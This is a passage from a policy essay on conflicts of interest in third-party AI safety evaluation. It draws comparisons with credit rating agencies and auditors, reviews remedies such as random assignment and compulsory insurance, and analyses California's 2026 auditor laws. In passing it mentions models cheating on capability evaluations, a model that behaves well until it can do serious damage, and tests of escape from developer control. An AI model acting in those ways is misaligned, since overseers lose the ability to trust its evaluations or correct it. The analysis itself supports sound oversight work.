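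One forecast says little about an assessor's skill, but assessors could make many forecasts about small failures. If an assessor gave a 5% probability to each of 100 unrelated failures and 15 of them happened, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Accurate forecasts of small failures wouldn't prove that the assessor could judge catastrophes, but repeated inaccurate ones would be a good reason to doubt it.

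Somebody also has to find out whether each event happened. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who co-sponsors a bill on independent oversight of AI, told The Indian Express that he believed the OpenAI incident was unprecedented but couldn't know, because reporting was still voluntary. If developers did not report their failures, an assessor that always forecast a low risk could earn an excellent score.

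## Where AI evaluation differs from credit rating and auditing

A rating agency can be badly wrong and still sell ratings if investors need them to comply with a rule. AI assessors have little such protection so far. Some of their other differences from rating agencies and auditors make the precedent more worrying.

### When a rating works as a licence

Law professor Frank Partnoy calls ratings that satisfy a rule "regulatory licenses". In his 2009 statement to the SEC, *Statement of Professor Frank Partnoy*, he cited the SEC's own rule that money market funds may buy only highly rated bonds. He argued that the rating agencies had moved from selling information to selling access to the market.

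The lender Mercury Finance failed to repay $17 million in 1997. Moody's and S&P had classed its debt as second-tier, and federal rules let a money market fund hold no more than 1% of its assets in second-tier debt. Three funds had about 5% of their assets in Mercury, but they had complied with the rule because two smaller agencies had classed the debt as first-tier, as Partnoy recounted in 1999.

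The SEC did not certify ratings from the agency DBRS for use in investment rules until February 2003, which makes it possible to estimate what such a licence is worth. Kisgen and Strahan (2009), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, found that after certification, a DBRS rating one notch better was associated with borrowing costs 0.39 percentage points lower. The effect came mainly from firms that DBRS rated higher than other agencies did, and it was larger near the boundary between investment grade and junk. If certification had only made investors trust DBRS more, its low ratings should have mattered as much as its high ones.

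*Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?* (2016) examines 1975 SEC rules that made ratings more important and protected the established agencies from new rivals. Firms rated after the rules changed were more likely to default than firms given the same rating before. This is weaker evidence about the effect of licences, because Moody's and S&P had started charging issuers only a few years earlier, and a before-and-after comparison could also reflect that change.

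Opp, Opp and Harris showed in a 2013 model that regulation can lead a rating agency to stop investigating issuers if it makes top grades valuable enough. Suppose 30 of 100 issuers are sound, a truthful top grade is worth 10 to each of them, and checking an issuer costs the agency 1. An agency that checks every issuer and charges the full value of its grades earns 200. If a rule makes any top grade worth an extra 2, that agency earns 260, while one that gives all 100 issuers the top grade without checking earns only the extra 2 from each, or 200. If the rule adds 3 instead, the agency that checks earns 290 and the one that doesn't earns 300.

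Regulators may still have good reason to use assessments. In a model by Matthias Efing, truthful ratings let a bank regulator restrain risky banks without restricting the rest. If banks and agencies collude, rules that ignore ratings do better than rules that use them, but the best outcome in the model comes from keeping ratings in the rules and disciplining the agencies.

An AI assessment currently has little value as a licence. California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, doesn't require developers to have an audit. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that follows the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Earlier versions offered developers more protection. One, described by the law firm Pillsbury, would have given certified developers an affirmative defence against some claims. Another, summarised by Plural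 Policy, would have required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

Provisions like those could be very valuable to developers. If a certificate halved a developer's 10% chance of losing a $500 million lawsuit, it would be worth $25 million to the developer even if the assessor learned nothing. Weil adds that a liability shield replaces a broad reason to reduce risk with a narrow reason to do whatever earns the shield. The version that California passed is less dangerous because the injured person's lawyers can attack a careless audit in court, which should make a careful audit worth more.

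The lack of a licence currently weakens the precedent, but lawmakers could easily create one. A procurement rule could do so without changing anyone's liability. If hospitals could buy only "independently assessed" systems and any assessor counted, developers would have reason to pay for the easiest pass. Compulsory assessment would have a similar effect. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would require it for the very largest developers, according to BillTrack50.

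### Diagnosis and assurance

A bond issuer usually knows its own finances well, but an AI developer often doesn't know what its model will do, so the developer has its own reasons to hire someone who is good at finding faults. When CAISI built a working attack on ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI got a chance to fix the product before criminals found the same weakness, so a more lenient tester would have been less useful to it.

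When a developer commissions testing for its own use, the work is private diagnosis. In public assurance, other people rely on the result, and the developer benefits from a favourable one whether or not it is accurate. A developer can therefore want a strict assessor for private diagnosis but a lenient one for public assurance. It could hire an aggressive red team, fix what the team finds, and then hire someone less demanding to write the published report. Paying for tough private testing therefore doesn't show that a developer's published assessments will be tough.

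The developer's interest in finding faults is also limited. It will pay to find faults that would lose it money or customers, but has less reason to look for those that would mostly hurt other people. Just before a release, it may prefer not to know about a fault that would take months to fix.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research distinguishes generating facts, for example by attacking a system's security, from analysing all the evidence to judge the overall risk. He doubts that one organisation should necessarily do both, since they require different skills. He also expects outsiders to generate only a small part of the evidence that matters when AI is most dangerous. If he is right, whoever gives the public assurance will depend heavily on what the developer finds privately, and a developer that investigated carefully could still withhold some of its findings from the assessor.

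The precedent therefore says little about developers' private use of evaluators. It remains relevant to what they publish.

### Whether non-profit assessors stay strict

METR, SecureBio and Redwood are non-profits, so they have no owners who could profit from lenient work. Their standing with donors and other researchers depends partly on finding problems. Shlegeris says that losing official relationships with developers would be a nuisance for Redwood but wouldn't threaten its existence. By contrast, losing Enron would have threatened the existence of Arthur Andersen's Houston office.

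Donor funding can lead evaluators to overstate risk, which is the opposite of the bias that inflated mortgage ratings. People who give money because they fear an AI catastrophe may find an alarming result more convincing than a dull one, and an evaluator that depends on them has some reason to provide it.

Growth could weaken these protections. An evaluator with a large staff has more salaries to pay and more projects that would stop if a developer withdrew access. Its employees may also have worked for developers or hope to later. Even without a financial motive, people who share friends and professional assumptions with a developer's staff may judge its work too leniently. Concern about future invitations has already affected how the Hugging Face investigators wrote their report.

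Commercial assessors such as Accenture can change the market without driving METR out of business, just by giving developers an alternative when they want a quicker or softer assessment. If any independent evaluator would satisfy a rule or a customer, METR could even lose work because of its reputation for strictness.

A certifier can keep the public's trust under commercial ownership. UL moved its testing business into a for-profit company in 2012, and people still trust its mark. But it is too early to tell whether buyers of AI will demand strictness as buyers of electrical goods do. Today's leading evaluators are non-profits, which is a good reason to expect them to cater less to developers, but that reason may not apply to new entrants, which may be commercial.

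### Dependence on a few developers

Evaluations of the most advanced AI models have fewer customers than credit ratings do, even ratings of mortgage securities. Thousands of companies issue ordinary bonds, so losing one rarely matters to a large rating agency. A much smaller group of investment banks arranged most mortgage securities, so each bank had more power over the agencies. Abrantes-Metz (2014), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Cause the European Sovereign Debt Crisis?*, links inflated ratings in structured finance to such buying power combined with rating shopping.

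DeAngelo's argument about large audit firms shows why this matters. Suppose an assessor can keep a client by being lenient, but will lose all its other income if anyone finds out. The table shows how likely exposure has to be before the assessor earns more by being honest.

| Where the assessor's income comes from | Share from one client | Honesty pays if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|
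| Two equal clients | 50% | 100% |
| Four equal clients | 25% | 33% |
| Six equal clients | 17% | 20% |
| Four equal clients for half, donors for the rest | 12.5% | 14% |

An assessor with only two clients never does better by being honest. Donations greatly strengthen the incentive to be honest, provided that donors would leave if they discovered the assessor had been lenient. Other commercial work would strengthen it in the same way.

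Concentration also helps relying parties, because with so few developers, journalists and researchers can check every system card and notice if a familiar assessor disappears. Developers also have few assessors to choose from, because few organisations can test a leading model. This gives established assessors some bargaining power, which they would lose if governments licensed many competitors. Overall, though, having so few customers makes the precedent apply more strongly, especially to assessors that depend on fees.

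### Harm to people who never chose the system

An example shows why Weil doubts that customers will demand strict assessment when most of the harm falls on strangers. Suppose a system has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm, of which the customer would bear 5%. A strict assessment and the repairs that followed would cost $200,000 and halve the risk. This would prevent an average of $500,000 of harm a year, so it is worth doing. But the customer's share of that saving is only $25,000, so the customer would rather have a cheaper system with an easier certificate.

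If victims could sue the developer for all of the harm, the developer would have reason to pay for a strict assessment itself. Weil points out that this incentive stops working when the harm exceeds what the company could pay, since a judgment for ten times its assets deters it no more than a judgment for twice its assets. To sue, victims also have to work out whose system harmed them.

Customers bear some of the harm. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files will care a lot whether the agent deletes them or leaks them to a competitor. For faults like these, AI resembles the electrical goods that UL tests, and customers may well demand strict assessment. Demand will probably be weakest for tests of whether a model could escape its developer's control or help a criminal attack somebody else.

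Bond ratings are too reassuring a precedent for AI evaluation, because investors in mortgage bonds stood to lose their own money and so at least some of them wanted accurate ratings. Gujarat's pollution audits and New York's emissions tests are closer to the AI case, because much of the harm fell on people who had no part in buying the audits or tests.

### Whether evaluation is the wrong tool

In *The Debasement of Ratings*, economist Charles Calomiris distinguishes inflated ratings, in which the agency deliberately understates risk, from low-quality ratings, which rely on flawed measurement. Changing who pays can reduce deliberate inflation, but it won't give an assessor a better test. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR treated cheating, whereas S&P's switch to issuer fees changed its ratings only slightly. These effects are measured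 in different units, but payment seems unlikely to be the main source of error in AI evaluation at present.

Poor measurement doesn't make the conflict of interest harmless, however, because it leaves more room for both unconscious bias and rating shopping.

Some critics think that poor measurement makes evaluation regimes the wrong tool. Testers can find particular dangers but can't show that a powerful system is safe, so a regime built on testing lets development continue until someone proves that a system is dangerous. These critics want the developer to prove safety first, as American drugmakers must before they sell a drug. They also argue that evaluations are useless unless a bad result stops something, and that they use money and talented people that could go to campaigns for laws requiring such a stop. Evaluators who need access to developers' systems may avoid saying how worried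 they are, and the public may take their silence as reassurance.

Defenders of evaluation reply that a law requiring proof of safety would need people to check it. Legislators may also find it easier to pass such a law if the tests and testing organisations already exist. This answers the point about the burden of proof well, because the law decides where that burden falls and evaluators can work under either rule. Outside scrutiny has also given the public information it would otherwise have lacked, as METR's Hugging Face report did. It is much harder to say whether the money spent on evaluation would have achieved more if spent on lobbying.

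The claim that imperfect scrutiny is better than none holds only if readers know how imperfect it is. In the earlier example, half of all systems are safe, and a pass on familiar tests raises the chance that a system is safe only from 50% to 53%. Suppose a customer will use a system only if it seems at least 70% likely to be safe. Without any test, the customer uses nothing. If the customer mistakes a pass on the familiar tests for a pass on the better, unfamiliar ones, it will put the chance at 75% and use any system that passes, including 80% of the unsafe ones. A customer who understood the tests would ignore the pass and be no worse off than with no test.

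Evaluators can reduce this danger by refusing to give a verdict their tests can't support, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6. A detailed report of what they found and couldn't find is also safer than a certificate, because it is harder for a careless reader to reduce to "safe".

### The form of the analogy that survives

Some leading AI evaluators take no fees, developers want harsh testing for their own use, and few rules yet reward developers for passing an evaluation regardless of how good the evaluation is. The comparison with mortgage ratings therefore goes too far if it implies that AI evaluations will become worthless because developers pay for them.

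A narrower analogy is more accurate. If a developer can choose the assessor, limit what it sees or decide what it publishes, and the people at risk can't check the result, public assurances will tend to be too favourable, even when the assessor is honest or works for free. Gujarat's pollution audits are a closer precedent than bond ratings. AI evaluation would become more like bond ratings if governments gave developers legal protection or access to customers in return for a pass from any assessor.

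## Changing who pays and who chooses

After the mortgage market collapsed, American officials looked for ways to stop issuers from choosing their rating agency or withholding its fee. Few of their remedies were properly tested, but people are now proposing AI versions of most of them.

### Fees due whatever the result

Banks used to get free previews of mortgage ratings from several agencies and pay only the one they hired. In June 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached agreements with S&P, Moody's and Fitch to end this. According to Mondo Visione's *Attorney General Cuomo Announces Landmark Reform Agreements* (2008), the agencies would charge for an initial review whether or not the bank hired them. They would also disclose every deal they reviewed, so investors could see when a bank had consulted an agency but not used its rating.

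An agency that gets paid whether or not the bank uses its rating has less reason to cater to the bank on the current deal, but it still wants the next one. The fee is also too small to deter much shopping. Suppose an extra review costs $500,000 and lets a bank sell another 2% of a $1 billion deal as AAA, at an interest rate 1.5 percentage points lower. The bank saves $300,000 a year, so it recovers the fee in less than two years.

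The disclosure rule was more promising, since issuers in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model stop shopping when investors can see which ratings they bought. But the agreements ran for only 42 months and covered only bonds backed by non-prime mortgages, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Rating Agencies Enter Into Cooperation Agreement*. Banks were issuing very few of these bonds by then, so the reform affected few deals. A fund manager quoted by Jackson (2008), in *Cuomo, Rating Agencies Announce Agreement on RMBS; Will Rate Lenders*, complained that the reform let the agencies earn more while excusing their past conduct.

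OpenAI already offers its outside assessors fees on these terms, so the remedy would change little there.

### Letting a neutral body choose

In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken under which a new board, instead of the issuer, would have chosen the agency that gave each structured security its initial rating. The board would have had to consider a lottery or rotation, and issuers could not have requested a particular agency, according to Vote Smart's *Credit Rating Agency Board*. MinnPost (2010) described another option, a partly random formula that favoured agencies with better records.

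Assignment would have prevented shopping for the first rating and removed most of the reason for catering. It might also have made it harder for banks to tailor securities to an agency's model, because they wouldn't have known which agency they would get. Banks could still have exploited weaknesses that all the models shared. Random assignment was part of the system that made Gujarat's auditors more accurate.

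A pure lottery gives careful agencies no more work than careless ones. Favouring agencies with good records would help, but only if the board could tell which agencies had them. That can be hard, since mortgage ratings looked accurate until house prices fell.

S&P objected that assignment could make agencies' opinions more alike and lead investors to think the government endorsed the ratings, International Business Times' *Senate Wall Street reform bill hits credit raters* reported. Senator Christopher Dodd, who wrote the main bill, thought the idea had merit but needed more study. The final Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study assignment and then introduce it unless another system would serve investors better, according to Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*.

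The SEC staff's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012) compared assignment with two alternatives and recommended a roundtable as the next step, according to the law firm Orrick. The commission itself took no view on the findings.

More than 25 experts attended the roundtable in May 2013. The three big agencies remained firmly opposed to assignment (Carrier Management, 2013), and S&P's president warned that it could be slow and costly and could create new conflicts. Speaking for the advocacy group Better Markets, Hall (2013) argued in *Opening Statement of Stephen Hall* that the SEC should adopt assignment without delay because the law's other reforms would not do enough about conflicts of interest.

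Ten years later, a rule on the issuer-pays conflict was still only an item on the SEC's agenda, according to an SEC commissioner's speech, *Statement on the Removal of References to Credit Ratings from Regulation M*. No trial had shown that assignment would fail. The delay was most likely because Congress had let the SEC keep looking for something better while the largest rating agencies opposed the plan.

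The worry about endorsement was reasonable while federal rules still relied on ratings. Dodd-Frank also required regulators to remove ratings from their rules, but the SEC didn't finish removing them from Regulation M, a set of rules against market manipulation, until 2023.

### Payment by users

Charging investors instead of issuers removes issuers' power over an agency's income, but people can then use the rating without paying for it. Suppose 1,000 businesses would each gain $5,000 from a good assessment of an AI system, and the assessment costs $1 million. Together they would gain $5 million, but none would pay for it alone, and each would rather wait for the others to buy it.

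Users may not want an accurate result either. A company keen to use a new AI model may prefer an assessor that finds nothing wrong with it, just as some insurers prefer generous bond ratings. Such preferences may be one reason investor-paid agencies have not been consistently more accurate than their rivals.

Users can share the cost by forming an association. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how more than 20 entrepreneurs founded a group to inspect and insure boilers after a boiler explosion killed one person at a German brewery in 1865. The group became the first TÜV. Boiler owners had good reason to want a strict inspector because an explosion could destroy their premises, whereas businesses that use AI have less reason to pay for tests of harms that would fall on other people.

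### Giving unhired agencies the same data

In 2009 the SEC tried to make hired agencies more honest without changing who hired them. Under its Rule 17g-5, a bank that gives information about a structured security to the agency it has hired must post the same information, at the same time, on a website that other registered agencies can use. The hired agency must also keep a list of the deals it is rating, so that its rivals know where to look. If the hired agency inflated a rating, a rival could publish a lower one.

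CREFC, MBA and SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking to Amend Rule 17g-5 under the Exchange Act* (2025) says the three trade groups knew of no such unsolicited rating since the rule took effect in 2010. The groups have an interest in saying this, because their members have to post the information and they want the SEC to drop the requirement. But the SEC's *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2019) had already reported a similar industry comment, that very few unhired agencies had even asked for access. In it, the SEC told its staff to look into whether the rule worked.

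The rule gave agencies data but no fee for producing unsolicited ratings, which can take as much work as paid ones and may annoy future clients. It also lets agencies use the data only to produce or monitor ratings. Kane, who ran the SEC's ratings office, asked in *The SEC's Office of Credit Ratings and NRSRO Regulation* (2020) whether agencies should also be able to use it to publish commentaries, which would presumably be cheaper.

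The SEC's *Supporting Statement* puts the cost of compliance at about $14.1 million a year, most of it for updating information on existing deals. Nobody seems to have carried out the threat of a rival rating in 15 years, so the threat can't put much pressure on agencies to be honest. If it did, $14.1 million a year would be a low price.

The rule may still have done some good. The trade groups complain that it slows down the conversations in which agencies give feedback on a deal's terms, but banks used conversations like these to negotiate their CDO ratings.

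Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that gave one assessor access to a model would have to offer the same access to other qualified assessors. This rule might get more use, because donors already pay some assessors to do work that no developer commissioned. It would make selective release harder, but more people would handle sensitive material, and someone would still have to fund the second assessment.

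### Pooled funds and donations

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which Koivula and Tlaie estimated in 2025 at about $10 million to $50 million. The upper figure is more than three times what METR received in contributions in 2024. An independent non-profit would run the fund. Assessors would have to move to a different developer after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

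A developer could no longer shop for an assessor or end the contract of a strict one. But developers as a group would still provide most of the money and would share an interest in tests they could all pass. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the initial funding. If contributions were voluntary, a developer that disliked the results could stop paying. A compulsory levy, like the one that funds the PCAOB, would prevent this.

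The fund could not give assessors access to a developer's systems, and a developer could still keep a bad report private unless the fund insisted on publishing it.

Assessors can avoid taking developers' money by relying on donations. Koivula and Tlaie call donations unpredictable and insufficient. METR has since raised a lot more, but less famous assessors may struggle to do the same. Donors also can't stop a developer from giving the best access to the most accommodating assessor they fund.

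### Government evaluators

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues write that public bodies can work independently of AI companies and use classified information. They would give governments a bigger role when it is important to prevent a risk and both companies and private assessors have other incentives. Because government work can be expensive and slow to adapt, they also consider contracts with outside specialists and grants to independent groups. They note that much of the work on biological risks doesn't require a security clearance, which weakens the secrecy argument for government testing.

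The UK's AI Security Institute and the US CAISI still rely on voluntary agreements for access. If developers denied them access, both bodies would have much less to show the politicians who fund them. Thurnherr and colleagues note that governments could require companies to give evaluators access.

A public evaluator with guaranteed access would have little reason to please a developer, but it might want to please its own government. A government that hopes its companies will lead the world in AI may not welcome a report that delays their next model.

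### Making the assessor pay for its mistakes

Weil proposed in July 2026 that the law require AI developers to carry liability insurance, with insurers doing the job that others would give to IVOs. An insurer would assess how much harm a developer was likely to cause and set the premium to match. An insurer that set the premium too low would lose money on claims, and one that set it too high would lose the developer to another insurer.

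Suppose a developer has a 4% chance each year of causing $500 million of insured harm, so claims average $20 million a year. An insurer that wrongly estimates the chance at 1% and charges only enough to cover that risk collects $5 million a year and loses an average of $15 million, whereas a hired evaluator that makes the same mistake keeps its fee.

The insurer also has reason to keep watching the developer after it sells the policy, and can make further cover conditional on the developer fixing problems. It could hire the same specialists as an IVO, or pay an independent evaluator to assess the developer. Policies would last a year, but a major change, such as a new frontier training run or the release of a model for anyone to download, would trigger a new assessment. Insurers would charge more when they couldn't tell how risky a developer was, so withholding evidence would raise a developer's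 premium.

Weil relies heavily on two precedents. The first is UL, which he thinks earned its authority in the decades when it answered to the fire insurers who had backed it. The second is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by American car insurers and rates cars for safety, including how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Pedestrians don't choose which cars other people drive, but nearly every state requires drivers to have liability insurance, so insurers pay for some of the pedestrians' injuries.

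The car institute is the better precedent for AI, because car insurers pay for harm to strangers, as insurers of AI developers would. But neither history proves that insurance made the assessors honest, because Weil doesn't compare the two organisations with similar certifiers that had no support from insurers. Also, groups of insurers supported both organisations, whereas an insurer assessing one AI developer would be competing for that developer's business.

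The developer could therefore still shop among insurers, and the lowest of several honest risk estimates will tend to be too low. Unlike a rating agency, an insurer that wins clients by underestimating their risks pays for the error itself, so it has reason to add a margin.

An insurer may take a long time to learn this lesson, though. If the chance of a claim is 4% a year, it has an even chance of going 17 years without one, and the managers who set the premium may have left by then. The insurer also pays only if someone traces the harm to the developer and has a valid claim, so failures that nobody notices cost it nothing.

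Weil says the government would need little expertise in AI, because it would only have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. This understates the task, because to set a sensible minimum, officials would have to estimate how much harm a developer's systems could do.

### Losses too large to insure

Weil concedes that some losses would exceed any insurer's capital. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the US $16 trillion and says an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. If a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. But if its insurer has only $1 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $1 million a year. Weil says that for risks like this, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor.

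He therefore wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones. He would keep public oversight of extreme risks. He also suggests making all leading developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes, as American law does with nuclear reactor operators. The government could cover part of the largest losses, as it does for terrorism, and courts could award punitive damages after a near miss.

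Weil argues that the precautions that prevent ordinary losses, such as better containment and monitoring, also make catastrophes less likely. This seems right for accidents like the Hugging Face breach. It is less convincing for a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do serious damage, because the insurer would see no small claims beforehand.

### What insurers cover now

Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, according to Weil. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies for losses from chatbots' mistakes, and some cyber insurers cover deepfake fraud and security failures caused by AI. These policies cover much smaller risks than the ones that worry Weil, but insurers have taken on unfamiliar risks before. They covered satellites before there was any record of losses, and nuclear reactors before one had melted down.

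Weil doesn't expect developers to buy enough insurance voluntarily, because a company that a catastrophe would bankrupt anyway gains little by insuring damage beyond what it could pay. An insurer can also exclude a danger it doesn't understand instead of assessing it. A law that required insurance would have to specify which harms a policy must cover, or a developer could comply by buying a policy that excluded the most serious ones.

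### The remedies compared

The table shows what each remedy would do on its own, applied to AI.

| Remedy | Shopping | Catering | Selective release | Building to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees due whatever the result | Makes it slightly more expensive | Reduces it, but the assessor still wants the next contract | No effect without disclosure | No effect |
| Assignment by a neutral body | Prevents it if developers can't refuse the assessor | Removes most of the reason for it | No effect unless publication is compulsory | Makes it harder if developers can't predict the assessor |
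| Payment by users | Prevents it if users choose the assessor | Assessors may cater to users instead | Prevents it if users get the full report | No effect |
| Equal access for unhired assessors | Exposes it if someone funds a second assessment | Exposes it on the same condition | Makes it harder on the same condition | Little effect unless the new assessors use different tests |
| Pooled fund that chooses assessors | Prevents it if developers can't refuse the assessor | Reduces it, but developers still control access | No effect unless the fund publishes reports | No effect |
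| Donations | No effect if developers choose whom to admit | Reduces it, but developers still control access | No effect if developers can block publication | No effect |
| Government evaluators | Prevents it only if access is compulsory | Reduces it, though governments have their own interests | Depends on who controls publication | No effect |
| Compulsory liability insurance | Continues, but the insurer pays for underestimating risk | Reduces it for losses the insurer could pay | Makes withholding evidence from the insurer costly | Gives the insurer a reason to look for it |

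## Licensing and independence rules for AI assessors

Lawmakers can also let developers choose and pay their assessors but regulate the assessors, much as Congress did with company auditors in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. California passed two such laws for AI in September 2026.

### The case for licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2023. A government would set safety targets, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to meet them. Developers would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to meet the targets at lower cost, and any that missed them could lose their licences.

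In 2025 Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, proposed a voluntary scheme in which developers that signed up with a licensed private body would get some protection from lawsuits over what their customers did with their models. Andrew Freedman's group Fathom promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are also voluntary for developers.

The main attraction of private verifiers is their expertise. Governments struggle to hire people who can test leading models, and detailed rules soon go out of date. Private verifiers could pay higher salaries and change their methods without waiting for a new law.

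A licence could also help customers who can't tell a good assessor from a bad one. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says outsiders have no way to tell whether a company can do the work. The field has no shared rules on independence, and many evaluators have commercial relationships with companies they might evaluate. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation start-up, says she always works out with the client what a good result would be. That may be unavoidable for an unusual product, but it gives the client a chance to shape the test. Fathom wants governments to license verifiers, so it has an interest in describing the field as disorganised, but the people it quotes are describing their own work.

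### Why a licence may not keep a verifier strict

Policy analyst Keller Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that licensed verifiers would do the minimum the government required and compete on speed and cost, because a verifier that did more would lose clients. He points out that the rating agencies also had government certification and still competed for the banks' business.

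Regulatory markets are meant to find cheaper ways to meet a target, so competition on cost would be harmless if the government could tell whether each verifier had met the minimum. The objection to it is much stronger when nobody can check, because a verifier can then save money by testing less, and its clients will see the lower price but not the reduced testing.

Regulators may also hesitate to punish a bad verifier. Scholl notes that the accountants for FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of just $745,000, and that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would be left. The same problem could easily arise with AI assessors. If only four or five organisations can test a leading model, revoking one licence would leave a serious shortage.

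A small penalty that a regulator is willing to impose can deter lenient reports better than a large one it rarely uses. Suppose a verifier gains 1 from a lenient report, its licence is worth 20, and there is a 50% chance that someone exposes the leniency. If the regulator always revoked the licence after exposure, the expected penalty would be 10. If it were willing to do so only one time in 20, the expected penalty would be 0.5, and leniency would be profitable. A fine of 5, imposed after half of exposures, would bring the expected penalty to 1.25, which is enough to deter the verifier.

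The verifier also needs penalties it can use against developers. Scholl says Hadfield and Clark would let private regulators impose meaningful penalties on developers, whereas a verifier under Fathom's plan could only refuse certification, which would cut off the verifier's own income.

Scholl also argues that assigning verifiers at random would remove the competition that is supposed to make them innovate. This is true of a simple lottery, but a regulator could instead give more work to verifiers that found more planted flaws, which would reward better testing rather than lower prices. The regulator would need expertise to run those trials, though, and regulatory markets are supposed to reduce the expertise that governments need.

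### What California enacted

Weil's July essay treated SB 813, California's bill on independent verification organizations (IVOs), as a failure. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version on September 9, along with AB 1405, which regulates AI auditors more generally.

The original SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models and withdraw certification from those that fell short, and given certified developers some protection in court. A later version would have created a state commission on AI safety, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The signed law includes neither the protection nor the commission. It keeps state-approved verifiers, but the state approves their expertise and independence, not the models they examine.

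The table compares the signed text of SB 813 on GovBuddy with the signed text of AB 1405 in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | No | No, but from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out audits of compliance with state law |
| Who chooses the assessor? | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays? | The developer may pay market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result | The developer may pay "reasonable compensation" |
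| Which conflicts matter? | Dependence on the developer's management, or financial ties that affect judgment | Interests likely to impair independence, auditing one's own work, and job talks during an audit |
| Who sees what? | The state gets an annual report on the verifier's methods and changes in its funding | The public sees the auditor's registration details, and the developer gets the audit report |
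| Does an audit affect liability? | It is relevant in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it | No provision |

On September 18, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up the process. State officials must publish the criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, and complete key work on the auditor registry by December 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The order also asked for advice on whether to place verifiers in developers' offices.

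### How a developer could still get a lenient audit

Neither California law prevents shopping. A developer can hire two registered auditors and use the more favorable report, and it doesn't have to disclose that it approached the other auditor. The laws may make shopping less effective by excluding incompetent auditors, but honest, competent auditors will still disagree.

The two laws do more to address catering. SB 813's rule on fees would ban the kind of payment that banks made for mortgage ratings. But an auditor would still have a reason to please a developer that might hire it again, and neither law limits how much of an auditor's income can come from one developer.

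Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, AB 1405 also doesn't list other services that an auditor can't sell to its client. Accenture's deal to promote Anthropic's products, for example, would be a problem only if it "would reasonably be expected to impair" Accenture's independence. Reasonable people could disagree about whether it would, and the auditor will usually be the first to decide.

Before passing the bill, legislators weakened its rule on auditors taking jobs with developers. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so they can start negotiating as soon as it ends. Legislators also narrowed the rule for people moving in the other direction. Someone who left a developer within the past 12 months can't audit work for which they had material responsibility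 there.

AB 1405 treats licensed accountants who follow their own profession's standards as meeting its independence rules, apparently including any stricter rules the state adopts later. This spares accounting firms from following two sets of rules, but it would also make it harder for California to fix a weakness in the accountants' standards.

Enforcement depends heavily on complaints. The state may investigate when someone reports a violation of AB 1405, and an auditor can't punish employees who report one. But a developer that gets a lenient audit has no reason to complain, and the people at risk probably won't know about it. Routine inspections, which seem to have improved financial audits, would be more likely to find lenient audits. SB 813 leaves the procedures for suspending an independent verification organization (IVO) to state officials, who could include inspections.

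Developers can still easily release audit findings selectively. The auditor must report any important gaps in its evidence or access, which relying parties need to know about. But it has to give the report only to the developer, and neither law requires the developer to publish it.

Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so an injured person's lawyers might obtain a bad report that the developer had hidden. This could make developers less likely to ignore an auditor's warning, but it could also discourage them from commissioning a strict audit, because the law doesn't require an audit and a bad report might help someone sue them. According to the law firm article on Mondaq, the exact meaning of SB 813's liability provision is unclear, but courts may count an audit in the developer's favour.

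### Making audits compulsory

Illinois has gone further than California. A law signed in July requires major developers of advanced AI to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would also make assessment compulsory for the largest developers. The White House Accord, by contrast, depends on developers' goodwill.

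A developer can't avoid a bad result by skipping the audit if the law requires one every year, but a lenient auditor then becomes more valuable to it. Compulsory audits could therefore increase shopping and catering unless the law also controls who chooses the auditor or someone checks the auditor's work.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It asks signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could exploit it by offering terms that careful evaluators won't accept, such as only four days for testing.

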